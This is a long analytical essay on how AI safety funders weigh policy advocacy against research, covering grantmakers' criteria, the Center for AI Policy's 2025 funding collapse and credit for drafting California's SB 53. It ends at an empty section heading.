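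The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large source of AI safety grants, relies on several recommenders, who give applicants anonymous feedback. Using several recommenders limits the influence of one person's taste only if they form their opinions independently. One recommender told the Center for AI Policy that they had mainly deferred to people in Washington. If three recommenders consult the same two insiders, their agreement adds little to the insiders' opinions. But an insider may have evidence that no publication list contains, such as which group's edit a congressional office accepted.

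Before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, it published criteria for its AI governance grants. It asked whether an applicant's activities fitted its theory of change, meaning its account of how the work would lead to the intended result. It also considered the applicant's track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, and whether the budget was cost-effective and the project was the right size for the programme. It described its evaluation as holistic and published no weights for the criteria.

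Papers and amended bills can both count towards a track record, and a grantmaker can judge cost-effectiveness by calculating briefings or reports per dollar. An advocate with no public results could still do well on strategy and awareness of risks, which she can explain in an interview. If the criteria aren't weighted, two grantmakers could rate an application the same on every criterion and still disagree about whether to fund it.

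Research and policy also competed directly for only some of this money. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the funder's governance grantmaking, explained in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that the funder divided its AI grants between alignment and governance. A lobbying group therefore competed first with other policy groups, but it still had to clear a general bar for benefit per dollar, because the funder could spend the money on another cause or save it.

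### A common unit for research and policy

One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund suggested a unit that would allow a direct comparison, the "micro-doom", which is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand, averts 100 micro-dooms.

Suppose a campaign costs $500,000 and has a 10% chance of winning an amendment that Congress would not otherwise pass. If the amendment would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the campaign averts 100 micro-dooms on average, or 200 per million dollars. Suppose also that a benchmark costs $200,000 and has a 20% chance of making developers run a test they would otherwise have skipped. If the test would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, the benchmark averts 40 micro-dooms on average, which is also 200 per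 million dollars.

The calculation uses citations and meetings only as evidence for the probabilities. That removes one source of legibility bias, but the grantmaker still has to rely on guesses. The campaign averts about 22 micro-dooms per million dollars if both guesses about it are three times too high, and 1,800 if both are three times too low. A funder that simply picked the highest estimates would also suffer from the optimizer's curse.

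By 2025 the manager had backed away from the idea. He told Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, that cost-effectiveness was very difficult to estimate correctly and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guesses. He believed most of his colleagues agreed. None of the funders Green-Lowe had approached ever gave him an estimate in micro-dooms or a target.

Green-Lowe replied that a rough number with honest error margins would probably be better than none, and would at least let grantmakers sort grants by order of magnitude. If they couldn't do even that, he argued, they knew too little to choose among individual projects and should fund every plausible one in the best category, which he thought was advocacy. This last step is weak, because someone who can't estimate the value of one campaign to within a factor of ten will struggle to show that campaigns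 in general do more good than research. His case for rough numbers is stronger, because a colleague can challenge a written guess of 10% much more easily than a general impression that a campaign is promising.

### The argument over policy grants in 2022

In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (2022), an applicant named Sam, who had worked on British policy, argued that the fund invited policy applications but almost never paid for new projects to influence policy. Sam found one such grant, from 2019, in the fund's public reports, and the fund mentioned at least one more that it hadn't written up. Sam also knew of five rejected applicants who had seemed competent, one of whom later got money elsewhere. Sam called this evidence circumstantial and acknowledged that the rejected projects might have done more harm than good.

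Asya Bergal, who led the fund at the time, agreed with much of the description. She said the fund regularly supported policy research, including GovAI's, but she set a much higher bar for projects that dealt directly with policymakers. She could think of three such grants in the previous year, and one of the grantees had asked the fund not to report the grant publicly.

Bergal worried that a policy project might promote a harmful law or turn AI safety into a partisan issue. It might also convince officials that people who cared about the long-term future were incompetent, or take up a position that a better group would later need. She thought the benefits were limited because the field had few good, concrete requests to make of policymakers. These objections, like Larks's doubts about outreach, didn't depend on how visible the results were.

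Habryka, who described himself as probably the fund's greatest sceptic of policy work, said he asked alignment researchers similar questions about why they expected to succeed. But he was more confident that some alignment research would work, and he expected less harm from a mediocre research project than from a mediocre policy one. He therefore expected less value from policy work on average.

In another reply, one of the managers wrote that nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish a write-up, because publicity usually harms such projects. The manager took this as some evidence that the projects were adversarial, and as a reason to be more sceptical of them. But if nearly all policy applicants make this request, it can't help the fund choose between them, and it lowers the score of the whole category.

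Ian, another commenter, thought grantmakers overrated the danger of accidental harm. He argued that lobbyists, agencies and legislators all try to shape a law, so they will usually block or dilute a bad idea from a small group. He pointed to Carrick Flynn's recent campaign for Congress, which had the backing of major Democratic donors and still hadn't made concern for the long-term future a partisan issue. Bergal agreed that harmful laws and partisanship were unlikely to result from most grants, but said they were more likely when a group was unusually good at getting its way. Ian's argument also weakens the applicants' case for funding, since lobbyists, agencies and legislators can block good ideas too.

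Sam also worried that outside experts could veto projects for unrelated reasons. If two experts each independently reject half of all proposals, only a quarter will get past both. A fund manager replied that the fund rarely consulted more than one or two people, but acknowledged that it probably wouldn't fund a policy project after a negative opinion. The manager added that the fund seemed to consult more experts about policy than about other work. Bergal had found a surprising amount of disagreement among policy experts, so an applicant's chances depended partly on which expert the fund asked.

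Sam later commented that the recipient of the fund's 2019 grant, a British parliamentary group for future generations, had brought about one policy change every nine months, at about £35,000 each. This measure of policy influence is easy to compare with other groups' costs, but a minor change in procedure counts the same as a major law, and the group gets credit for changes that others probably wanted too.

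The fund later gave a more mundane reason for making fewer grants in policy than in technical safety, which was that it received few policy applications. Policy already had many established organisations that could hire newcomers, while technical safety had only a handful, so technical researchers needed individual grants more. The fund also said that its connection with effective altruism made its policy grants hard to publicise, and that it often referred policy applicants to other funders.

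Both explanations can be true, because a high bar discourages people from applying. In the post, Sam had told policy applicants to stop applying to the fund and try funders who were keener on policy. A few years of such advice would reduce applications even if the managers had since changed their minds.

### Four explanations for the same grants

Suppose a fund makes 27 research grants and 3 advocacy grants in a year. At least four explanations would fit.

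| Explanation | Research applications funded | Advocacy applications funded | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few advocates apply | 27 of 90 | 3 of 10 | Equal success rates |
| Tax law makes lobbying expensive to fund | 27 of 90 | 3 of 30 | Donors without a tax advantage fund the rejected groups |
| Grantmakers fear backfire | 27 of 90 | 3 of 30 | Written estimates of harm, made before the decision |
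| Grantmakers undervalue hidden results | 27 of 90 | 3 of 30 | Rejected groups' scores rise on average after confidential interviews |

In the first case, the fund treats both kinds of work alike. In the other three, it funds 30% of research applications and 10% of advocacy applications, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right even from the success rates.

American donors can usually deduct gifts to ordinary charities, which may do only limited lobbying. Gifts to 501(c)(4) organisations, which can lobby much more freely, aren't deductible. Suppose a $1 million gift to a charity saves a donor $350,000 in tax. At the same net cost, the donor could give a lobbying group only $650,000, so the group would have to do about 54% more good per dollar to match the charity. When Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy, it mentioned less favourable tax treatment as one reason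 money for such groups was scarce.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) uses a hypothetical $1 million grant to show how possible harm lowers a grant's expected value. If the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. Adding a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm cuts that to 20 units and doubles the cost to $50,000 per unit. The funder could accept many grants that achieved nothing, because a few great successes would make up for them, but it could tolerate fewer that did harm.

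The funder had this problem more often in governance than in technical research. For example, it wasn't sure whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce the danger or shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. In 2021, after hundreds of hours discussing such goals with other specialists, Muehlhauser reported very little consensus about which ones would do more good than harm. He gave two other reasons for the problem, and like the first, they don't concern the visibility of results: a shortage of people with the right interests and skills, and the difficulty of designing research projects for people who didn't share the funder's focus on the distant future.

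Technical research can also backfire, because a safety technique may make models more capable or help a company sell them sooner. Open Philanthropy acknowledged some doubt of this kind about its technical grants. A funder applies a double standard if it carefully lists the ways a lobbying campaign might go wrong but treats a disappointing paper as harmless.

Legibility bias could still lower an advocate's score after a grantmaker has allowed for the law and possible harm. Reviewers' backgrounds could have a similar effect. During the 2022 argument, a commenter noticed that the Long-Term Future Fund's website listed four managers, all with computer science degrees and none with policy experience. The list was out of date, and the fund had added Rebecca Kagan, who had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and political campaigns. Someone with her experience might recognise that a meeting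 with a Senate office had gone well, when a computer scientist would see only that it had taken place.

### Looking for drift in the grants

The Long-Term Future Fund accepted about 30% of all applications in the year to March 2023. Bergal's three grants for contact with policymakers belong to a slightly earlier year, so the comparison is rough. Three grants would match the overall success rate if ten such projects had applied, but the rate would be only 10% if thirty had. Bergal's own statement that she set a higher bar is therefore better evidence of unequal treatment than the number of grants.

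Of the fund's 20 fictional grants, about nine concern technical AI safety and three or four concern AI policy or governance, but none pays anyone to lobby. The fund drew them from its ranked applications, including some it could have funded only with a much larger budget. If it had been narrowly rejecting many lobbying projects, one might have appeared in the bottom two tiers. Those tiers contain only eight examples, though, and a lobbying project with a very low score wouldn't have made the list.

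Open Philanthropy's record is evidence against a simple drift towards technical work. Its 2020 statement lists 37 grants since 2015 that were at least partly for AI governance. It estimated that 22 of them went almost entirely to governance, and 14 of those 22 dated from 2020. By Green-Lowe's account, in 2025 it was spending more than $100 million a year on AI governance, over ten times what the Long-Term Future Fund had given to all causes in the year to March 2023. It would hardly have spent that much if it saw value only in benchmarks. Ruling out a drift would also require knowing how fast technical grants grew and how much money each kind of applicant asked for.

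The 2020 list does fit the narrower claim that funders prefer policy research to advocacy. The recipients were mostly universities and think tanks, such as Stanford, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, which publish reports. But Open Philanthropy also wanted governments to get better advice, and named two Washington think tanks, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Wilson Center, as grantees that provided it. So some of the money for think tanks paid for advice as well as reports, and the list doesn't show how much went to each.

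The funder valued influence that a publication count would miss. Its statement opens with a case from 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the resulting report, presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed to draft a law with their staff. By 2013 the programme created by that law had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Nunn later said publicly that the report had an "astounding effect" on senators, which is better evidence of influence than most policy groups get. But the senators' staff had already been working on a similar scheme, so the report's counterfactual impact remains uncertain.

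### Researchers and advocates

In 2025, Green-Lowe estimated that the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates worked on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. He went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages and sorted people mainly by job title. He counted policy analysts as researchers and communications directors as advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out technical safety researchers, so the ratio only compares two kinds of policy work. Outsiders can't easily check his sorting because he shares the list only privately, as some groups on it prefer not to attract attention.

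The ratio of researchers to advocates falls from 3.6 to about 3 if it accounts for the advocacy that researchers do themselves. If 200 researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective as full-time advocates, they add the equivalent of 10 full-time advocates. That leaves about 180 researchers and 65 advocates, or 2.8 to one. The choice of whom to include affects the ratio about as much. Green-Lowe left out the ten people at his own group because he expected them to lose their jobs, and counting them all as advocates would lower the original 3.6 to 3.1. He also left out 22 people at Epoch AI, and counting them as researchers would raise it to 4.0.

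Green-Lowe, who needed donors to move money to advocacy, thinks the field should have more advocates than researchers. He thinks governance research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so it is worth more when there are many advocates. He compares the field to a building crew. One surveyor is a good investment among 1,000 builders, but in a crew of two, both should build. The comparison works if the crew already has a plan. Muehlhauser's difficulty in 2021 was that the specialists couldn't agree on a plan, and more advocates wouldn't have solved that.

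Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that the field now has plenty of good proposals, but that most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He would like at least one advocate per researcher, and perhaps three. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that holds such conversations, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He also cites a ratio of 3.6, but he takes it from Green-Lowe, so it isn't independent confirmation.

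Segerie blames the imbalance partly on status. People in AI safety admire research, and he thinks that people who evaluate think tanks often have researchers' instincts and like new arguments. "There is no h-index for minds changed," he writes, referring to a common citation metric for researchers. A status bias and a legibility bias would lead to similar grants but need different remedies. A reliable way to count changed minds would reduce a legibility bias, but grantmakers who favor researchers out of admiration might continue to do so.

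Segerie also criticizes funders for treating repetition as redundancy. A second paper with the same result may add little, but he argues that officials rarely change their minds after one conversation and need to hear the same message from independent people. He cites research by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A funder that asks what each group adds on its own might reject the fifth group to visit a ministry, even if the minister acts only after five visits. But the fifth visit could equally achieve nothing, and funders can't learn from a study of voters how many visits a minister needs.

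Advocates can also trust counts too much. Segerie searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI to show how rarely people raise the gravest risks, and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader used the AI model Claude to look for the same idea in other words, and found that 108 submissions, about 7%, raised loss of human control or similar concerns. Segerie agreed that his search term had been too narrow, but maintained that fewer than 1% explicitly discussed existential risk.

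Segerie reports that AI safety leaders surveyed by the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026 named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities. If grantmakers share that view, a lack of money for advocates probably isn't due to a belief that policy doesn't matter. It could still be due to legal limits, fear of harm, or the difficulty of telling good advocates from bad ones. Segerie's summary groups advocacy with policy and governance, so it doesn't show whether the leaders wanted more lobbyists or more papers about regulation.

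## The Center for AI Policy and its funders, 2023–2025

A funder that wants more advocacy still has to decide which advocates to fund. Several funders had to decide whether to fund Green-Lowe's own group, the Center for AI Policy, which ran out of money in 2025.

### From launch to closure

Four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics, launched the Center in June 2023 to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. The group made its first professional hires that winter, but many of the volunteers left soon after. Green-Lowe, hired as legislative director, ended up drafting bills, recruiting and managing staff, and writing funding applications. The team averaged about six people from the launch until January 2025, when it reached ten.

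The Center's main proposal was a model law, first published in April 2024. Developers of the most advanced AI systems would have to undergo private audits, and a small government office could block a release if it found an audit inadequate. A revised version in April 2025 relied more on private auditors and less on officials, to appeal to Republicans. Green-Lowe didn't expect Congress to pass the law soon. He wanted a finished plan and trusted contacts ready for when a disaster or a popular movement made Congress want to act. Much of the Center's value would therefore appear late or not at all.

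The Center raised money easily in 2024. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that he spent about 80 hours finding each new employee and one hour raising that person's pay for the year. In 2025, the Center's funding fell by more than half. When Green-Lowe (2025) published *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)* that May, the Center had about $150,000 left and was spending about $133,000 a month, mostly on salaries and health insurance. He wrote that without new money it would have to lay off its whole team at the end of the month.

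He listed eight funders that had turned the Center down, including Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. The list also named Manifund, a website that raises money for charitable projects. A Manifund representative replied that Manifund hadn't spoken with the Center before, and offered to pass on at least $50,000 if the Center could raise that much through the site. One reader of the appeal gave $30,000 and Michael Dickens, who had rated the Center highly in his 2024 analysis, gave $10,000, together enough to keep the Center open for about nine days.

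By the summer the Center had laid off most of its staff. It continued only its confidential reviews of bills and a network that trains young AI safety advocates. The Center estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000 in all.

### What the Center had to show

The figures below are the Center's own, from May 2025. "Earned media" means news coverage that a group doesn't pay for.

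| Result | Number | Type | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings with congressional offices | 406 | Output | Very little |
| Events | 20 | Output | Public announcements |
| Pieces of earned media | 46 | Output | The articles and broadcasts |
| Research papers | 14 | Output | The papers |
| Edits that offices accepted in draft bills | 3 | Outcome | Nothing, since the offices are secret |
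| Congressional press releases quoting the Center | 3 | Outcome | The press releases |
| Edited bills that became law | 0 | Outcome | The public record, if the bills were known |

The Center also counted 122 blog posts, 70 newsletters, 16 podcast episodes and 13 filings with government agencies. The group, which had two lobbyists at the time of the appeal, averaged about four meetings a week.

Green-Lowe said the Center cost its donors about $2 million. That is roughly $4,900 per meeting or $670,000 per accepted edit, but both figures overstate the cost because the same money also paid for the Center's other work. A donor would also need similar figures from other lobbying groups to judge whether either cost was high.

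Besides protecting the finances of safety officials, the accepted edits gave a safety office more power and directed new powers to an agency able to use them. Green-Lowe described the members of Congress involved as fairly senior and blamed the bills' failure on an unusually unproductive Congress. This explanation is plausible, but it also means nobody knows whether the edits would have survived the rest of the legislative process.

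A press release that quotes the Center for AI Policy's endorsement is weaker evidence than an edit to the bill, because it leaves the text unchanged. It does show that the sponsor was willing to be publicly associated with the group. The number of endorsements depends on what is counted. A later list from the Center includes seven bills whose sponsors had published its endorsement, up from three press releases in May. One of the seven protects whistleblowers at AI companies, and Green-Lowe was still waiting for a bill of that kind when he wrote the appeal. Some of the others may have been left out of the earlier count because their sponsors published the endorsement somewhere other than in a press release.

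The Center was the only organisation listed in support of a bill to spend $5 million on customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA, so without it the bill would have had no listed endorsements. It is less clear whether the endorsement made a difference. A former member of the Center's policy team cites research showing that bills with more endorsements tend to attract more co-sponsors, but a popular bill may attract more of both.

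The Center may also have influenced a letter by Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom it had endorsed after he pledged to promote AI safety. Kean later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, and Green-Lowe noticed wording similar to the Center's questionnaire for candidates. Both documents were public, so anyone could compare them, but Kean might have written the letter without the Center's influence.

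### Why funders said no

Most of what outsiders know about the refusals comes from Green-Lowe, who had an obvious stake. But he published the emails from Open Philanthropy and Longview in full, and he sent the five largest funders a draft of his criticism so they could correct errors.

Open Philanthropy gave the most detailed reply. It thought highly of the Center's policy ideas and considered its lobbying record better than it had first believed. However, it doubted the group's political aptitude and concluded that its counterfactual impact fell short of the especially high bar it set for lobbying organisations. It thought the Center had shown more skill at developing policy and educating officials, work that an ordinary charity could do. It added that several other advocacy groups were doing great work and that there weren't enough donors to fund them all.

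The reply contained no scores, and Green-Lowe couldn't tell how Open Philanthropy had assessed political aptitude. But the funder had evidently looked beyond publications. The Center had been sending it information for months, and the funder's opinion of the Center's lobbying had improved.

Longview told the Center that it was doing good work, but that Longview's donors couldn't fund every promising opportunity in AI policy. If that was its reason, Longview was comparing the Center with other policy grants, so a preference for technical research wouldn't explain its decision. Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of whom had deferred to people in Washington, also preferred other policy groups. Some credited those groups with more changes that wouldn't otherwise have happened, but didn't tell Green-Lowe which ones.

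The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection in March 2024. One of its managers, who had worked at the Center, told Green-Lowe that political advocacy seemed unpromising in general and that the Center wasn't getting the results he wanted. The manager repeatedly offered to write up his objections but never did. Another manager worried that the Center was confusing the danger of unreliable AI with the danger of human extinction, and might give up clarity to gain influence. Green-Lowe pointed him to three articles in which the Center openly discussed extinction, and got no direct answer.

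At least one major donor described estimating how much good a group's bills would do if they passed, then assessing how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe objected that the Center's proposals were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do much more good.

Suppose a modest bill is worth 20 points and an ambitious law is worth 1,000. Raising the bill's chance of passing by 25 percentage points is worth 5 points, and so is raising the law's chance by 0.5 percentage points. A donor can see the modest bill clear a committee. But if the ambitious law never gets a hearing, the donor can't tell whether a group raised the law's chances by 0.5 percentage points or by 0.005, which would be worth only 0.05 points. Green-Lowe was right that a small chance of a great success can justify a grant, but he couldn't show the donor how small the chance was.

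### The case for written scores

Green-Lowe thought the funders' informality contributed to bad decisions. He had spent five years at HomeBase, which ran yearly funding competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Applicants knew the scoring rules in advance. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. For criteria that couldn't be measured in numbers, the rules described what independent judges should look for, and HomeBase averaged the judges' scores. It then published the results so applicants could see who had won and why.

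He wanted AI safety funders to adopt a similar rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. For advocacy, he suggested looking at meetings with politicians, events that attract them, favourable news coverage, endorsements in congressional press releases, and edits to bills, taking into account how important each edit was. Grantmakers could overrule the total if they explained why in writing.

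The cost seemed manageable to him. Foundations typically spend 11% to 15% of their grants on administration. At that rate, Open Philanthropy's $100 million a year for AI governance would come with an administrative budget of $11 million to $15 million, and 5% of that would be around $600,000 a year, enough for a couple of people to work on scoring full-time. He guessed that it would cost a smaller donor $50,000 to hire an analyst for three months to write criteria and run one round of grants.

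A grantmaker who writes a rubric has to choose her standards before she knows which applicants they will favour, and applicants can use the rubric to learn what to aim for. Green-Lowe wrote that if donors had stated their expectations in 2023, he might have refused the job as impossible on the budget, or changed the Center's work to meet those expectations.

HomeBase has formal criteria, as do some American foundations that Green-Lowe found, though a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund in the world had them. The manager also said that his fund deliberately included people with different principles. Green-Lowe suggested that each manager could write a separate rubric, so these differences needn't rule rubrics out.

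Choosing the points is the bigger problem. An apartment is close to the goal of a rehousing programme, whereas a meeting with a congressional aide is several steps away from safer AI. Suppose one group has 400 meetings and three accepted edits, and another has 50 meetings and eight edits. If a meeting earns one point and an edit earns 20, the first group wins by 460 to 210. If an edit earns 100, the second wins by 850 to 700. With a written rubric, people can at least challenge the choice between 20 and 100. But to choose well, funders would need to know how past grants had turned out, and Green-Lowe himself argued that they get very little feedback of this kind in AI governance.

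Rubrics could also worsen legibility bias. Three of his five suggested measures are outputs. The Center's secret edits would score nothing unless the funder accepted confidential evidence, as the REF does. A cautious official who had to defend every score might prefer to award points for things anyone can verify.

### Would groups inflate the numbers?

One grantmaker defended vague standards by appealing to Goodhart's law. He said that if funders scored advocates by their number of congressional meetings, groups might schedule hundreds of poor meetings with staff who had little influence over AI policy. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could add a score for quality, and keep adding factors until the total reasonably approximated what it wanted.

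He compared a good rubric to a restaurant inspection. Owners know in advance that the inspector will look for clean dishes and fresh food, but the easiest way to appear clean is to actually clean the restaurant. He accepted that a one-page checklist would fail for a billion-dollar grant, because that much money would tempt even well-meaning people to look for loopholes. With a five-page rubric and a million-dollar grant, he thought inflating the results would usually not be worth the trouble.

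The quality score would help with the grantmaker's example. Suppose a lobbyist can hold ten meetings with junior aides in the time it takes to arrange one with a committee's senior lawyer. She scores higher by meeting the aides if every meeting earns one point, but higher by meeting the lawyer if that meeting earns 15. If the funder judges quality by job title, though, she earns the same 15 points even when the lawyer doesn't listen. To find out whether he listened, the funder has to ask him, which takes much longer than counting meetings.

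Green-Lowe's argument about the size of the grant is also weak. The Center needed $1.6 million a year, so a $1 million grant would have covered more than 60% of its budget. A group that may close without the money has a strong reason to look for loopholes in the rubric, though most people at such groups presumably wouldn't want to mislead donors.

One weakness in the grantmaker's position is that the Center advertised its 406 meetings even though, by Green-Lowe's account, no funder had told it how many to hold. Groups that don't know the standard will guess, and a large number of meetings is an obvious guess. A funder worried about inflated counts could write down its criteria and keep the point values private. Its staff would then have to apply the same standard to everyone. Applicants would have no precise target, but they would also have less to plan with, which was a large part of Green-Lowe's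 complaint.

### Bias, weak performance or stronger rivals

Green-Lowe believed that grantmakers favoured research because most of them had done research themselves. He estimated that their teams included four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate. A long-standing preference for research could explain why advocates receive so little money overall, and why he had counted so few of them relative to researchers. It doesn't easily explain why the Center received much less in 2025 than in 2024.

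The Center had many more meetings, articles and papers to report in 2025 than a year earlier, yet its reputation among funders had fallen. A funder that scored groups by visible activity would have found it a strong candidate. It had less evidence of outcomes, the best of which was three edits that outsiders couldn't look up. Legibility bias may have reduced the credit it received for those edits. Funders could have checked the edits by interviewing the offices in confidence, but neither of the emails that Green-Lowe published mentions such interviews.

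There is better evidence that funders had doubts about the organisation. The former policy staff member wrote after the closure that the Center had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable roles and lacked important skills, including technical expertise. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. He had expected to blame funders' general opposition to advocacy, but people who knew the funders persuaded him that the Center's own mistakes mattered more than he had thought. He admired the Center's work and had no reason to exaggerate its faults, so his account deserves some weight. He reported that nobody he spoke to thought the Center had done more harm than good.

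One of the founders left in spring 2024. Green-Lowe said the founder had found political change harder than expected, doubted the Center was powerful enough to succeed before superintelligent AI arrived, and wanted to do more research and writing. Green-Lowe agreed that donors should consider the departure, but thought they had given it far too much weight.

The informal judgement that hurt the Center in 2025 had helped it in 2024, when it raised money suspiciously easily. Donors who gave six-figure sums after half an hour can't have examined much evidence, and some may have been trusting the founders' reputations. If they were too generous, part of the fall in funding in 2025 was a correction.

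Open Philanthropy explained that the competition had improved. It had already made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another Washington advocacy group with a much bigger team. The Center's former staff member guessed that lobbying and similar direct advocacy received about 2.5% of all AI safety funding, or $20 million a year, which would support about a dozen groups of the Center's size. He was 90% confident that the share was between 1% and 15%. Still, a funder that believed in lobbying could choose to spend its limited budget on other lobbyists.

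More competition reduces a group's counterfactual impact only where its rivals do the same work. Green-Lowe acknowledged that other organisations were better placed to promote moderate bills, such as those funding voluntary safety standards. But his former colleague knew of no remaining group developing laws as ambitious as the Center's. If the colleague was right, rivals could replace the Center's work on moderate bills much more easily than its work on the model law.

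Management problems and stronger rivals both fit the timing better than a constant bias towards research. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a group with management problems is likely to be among the first to lose funding when better applicants appear. A bias could still have lowered every advocacy group's chances of funding and left less money for them to compete over.

### What a refusal tells the next donor

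Someone reading the appeal in May 2025 had less than a month to decide and couldn't investigate most of this. One commenter warned of adverse selection, in which the groups still looking for money tend to be those that better-informed funders have already rejected. He pointed out that funders often have private information and good reasons not to criticise a group publicly. He was also sceptical that legal and political difficulties explained so many refusals, because funders who liked the Center could have recommended it to donors who didn't face those difficulties. He did not claim to know whether the Center was effective.

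The funders' refusals are stronger evidence about the Center's quality if the funders judged it independently. Suppose a donor initially thinks the Center is equally likely to be good or weak, and that each funder rejects 60% of good groups and 90% of weak ones. One refusal lowers the chance that the Center is good from 50% to 40%. Eight independent refusals lower it to about 4%. If all eight funders relied on the same adviser, their refusals count as only one, and the chance falls only to 40%. If they refused only because lobbying groups are awkward to fund, they would have rejected good and weak groups alike, and the chance stays at 50%.

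The real case was probably a mixture. Some funders told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that the Center wasn't a good use of money, and another said it had consulted its advisers. He didn't know who the third parties and advisers were or whether they had spoken to one another. A second commenter worried that if small donors always follow large ones without understanding their reasons, the field will never have independent funding.

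Green-Lowe said he would probably have accepted a refusal if a funder had told him whom the Center had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic, but no funder did. A funder would have stayed silent whether it had damaging information it had promised to keep secret or only a vague impression. Dickens, who admitted he knew little about politics, considered the possibility that the Center was ineffective for some reason outsiders couldn't see. He thought it more likely that large donors were too timid about political action, and he sent his $10,000 after sleeping on the decision.

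## Credit for drafting laws: California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act

Drafting credit is evidence that a group wrote or changed text in a bill, rule or standard. It is worth more than a meeting count because the text can become law. Nobody outside Congress can look up the Center for AI Policy's three accepted edits, because the group won't name the offices involved. California publishes much more about where its bills come from, so SB 53, an AI safety law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a good test of drafting credit.

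SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and starts planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

### Who was behind SB 53

In California, a bill's author is a legislator, and its sponsors are usually outside groups that helped develop it and campaign for it. SB 53's author was State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), an official summary for senators, lists three groups as the bill's "source": Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The first two work on AI policy, and the third campaigns on economic issues. An Assembly committee named the same three groups.

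Two of SB 53's co-sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode (then called Encode Justice), had also co-sponsored SB 1047, along with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom asked a working group of experts to study how the state should regulate the most advanced models. One of the group's three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

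SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. Wiener's February 2025 version mainly protected whistleblowers, and the version in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* combined that protection with CalCompute. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May. Wiener added the transparency and incident-reporting rules in July, after the working group published its final report, so the unanimous vote is not evidence of support for them.

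Before Newsom signed, Wiener and all three sponsors gave the working group much of the credit. In a July press release, Encode AI (2025) described the new provisions as drawing on the experts' recommendations. The Secure AI Project and its allies sent legislators a letter that matched clauses of the bill to passages in the working group's report. For example, the report favoured mandatory incident reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users, and SB 53 requires developers to report incidents and allows the public to do so.

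Newsom's office also credited the working group. Its *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes Wiener and the group's three leaders but names none of the sponsors. On the same day, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) described the law as the end of a multi-year campaign led by Wiener and the three sponsors.

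| Claim | Who makes it | What the public record confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsoring SB 53 | All three groups | Confirmed by both houses |
| Basing the new rules on the working group's report | Wiener and the sponsors | Many clauses follow the report, but some depart from it |
| Leading a multi-year campaign | Economic Security California Action, for itself, Wiener and the other sponsors | Two of the groups also sponsored SB 1047, but nothing shows who led |
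| Helping to defeat a federal ban on state AI laws | Encode | Encode's open letters can be checked, but their effect can't |

The working group endorsed no bill, and both sides quoted its report. Trade groups pointed out that the report warned against rules based on a developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can also build powerful models. But SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million a year, a clause that came from the legislature. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed a threshold of $100 million to spare smaller startups. The committee also proposed that developers report imminent dangers within 24 hours, which is now law. Legislators and their staff therefore have a better documented claim to credit for some clauses than any sponsor does.

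Older work also contributed to SB 53. In its second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), from September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the working group's report as inspirations for the bill. SB 1047 had already included CalCompute. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 but is not listed as a sponsor or registered supporter of SB 53. A donor who relied on those lists would give it no credit for SB 53.

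The list of supporters is a poor measure in other ways. The committee's version has 56 entries, three of which are names for Encode. It also includes the Center for AI Policy, which had laid off most of its staff by that summer. Signing on takes little effort, and the list doesn't show who did more.

### What opponents removed

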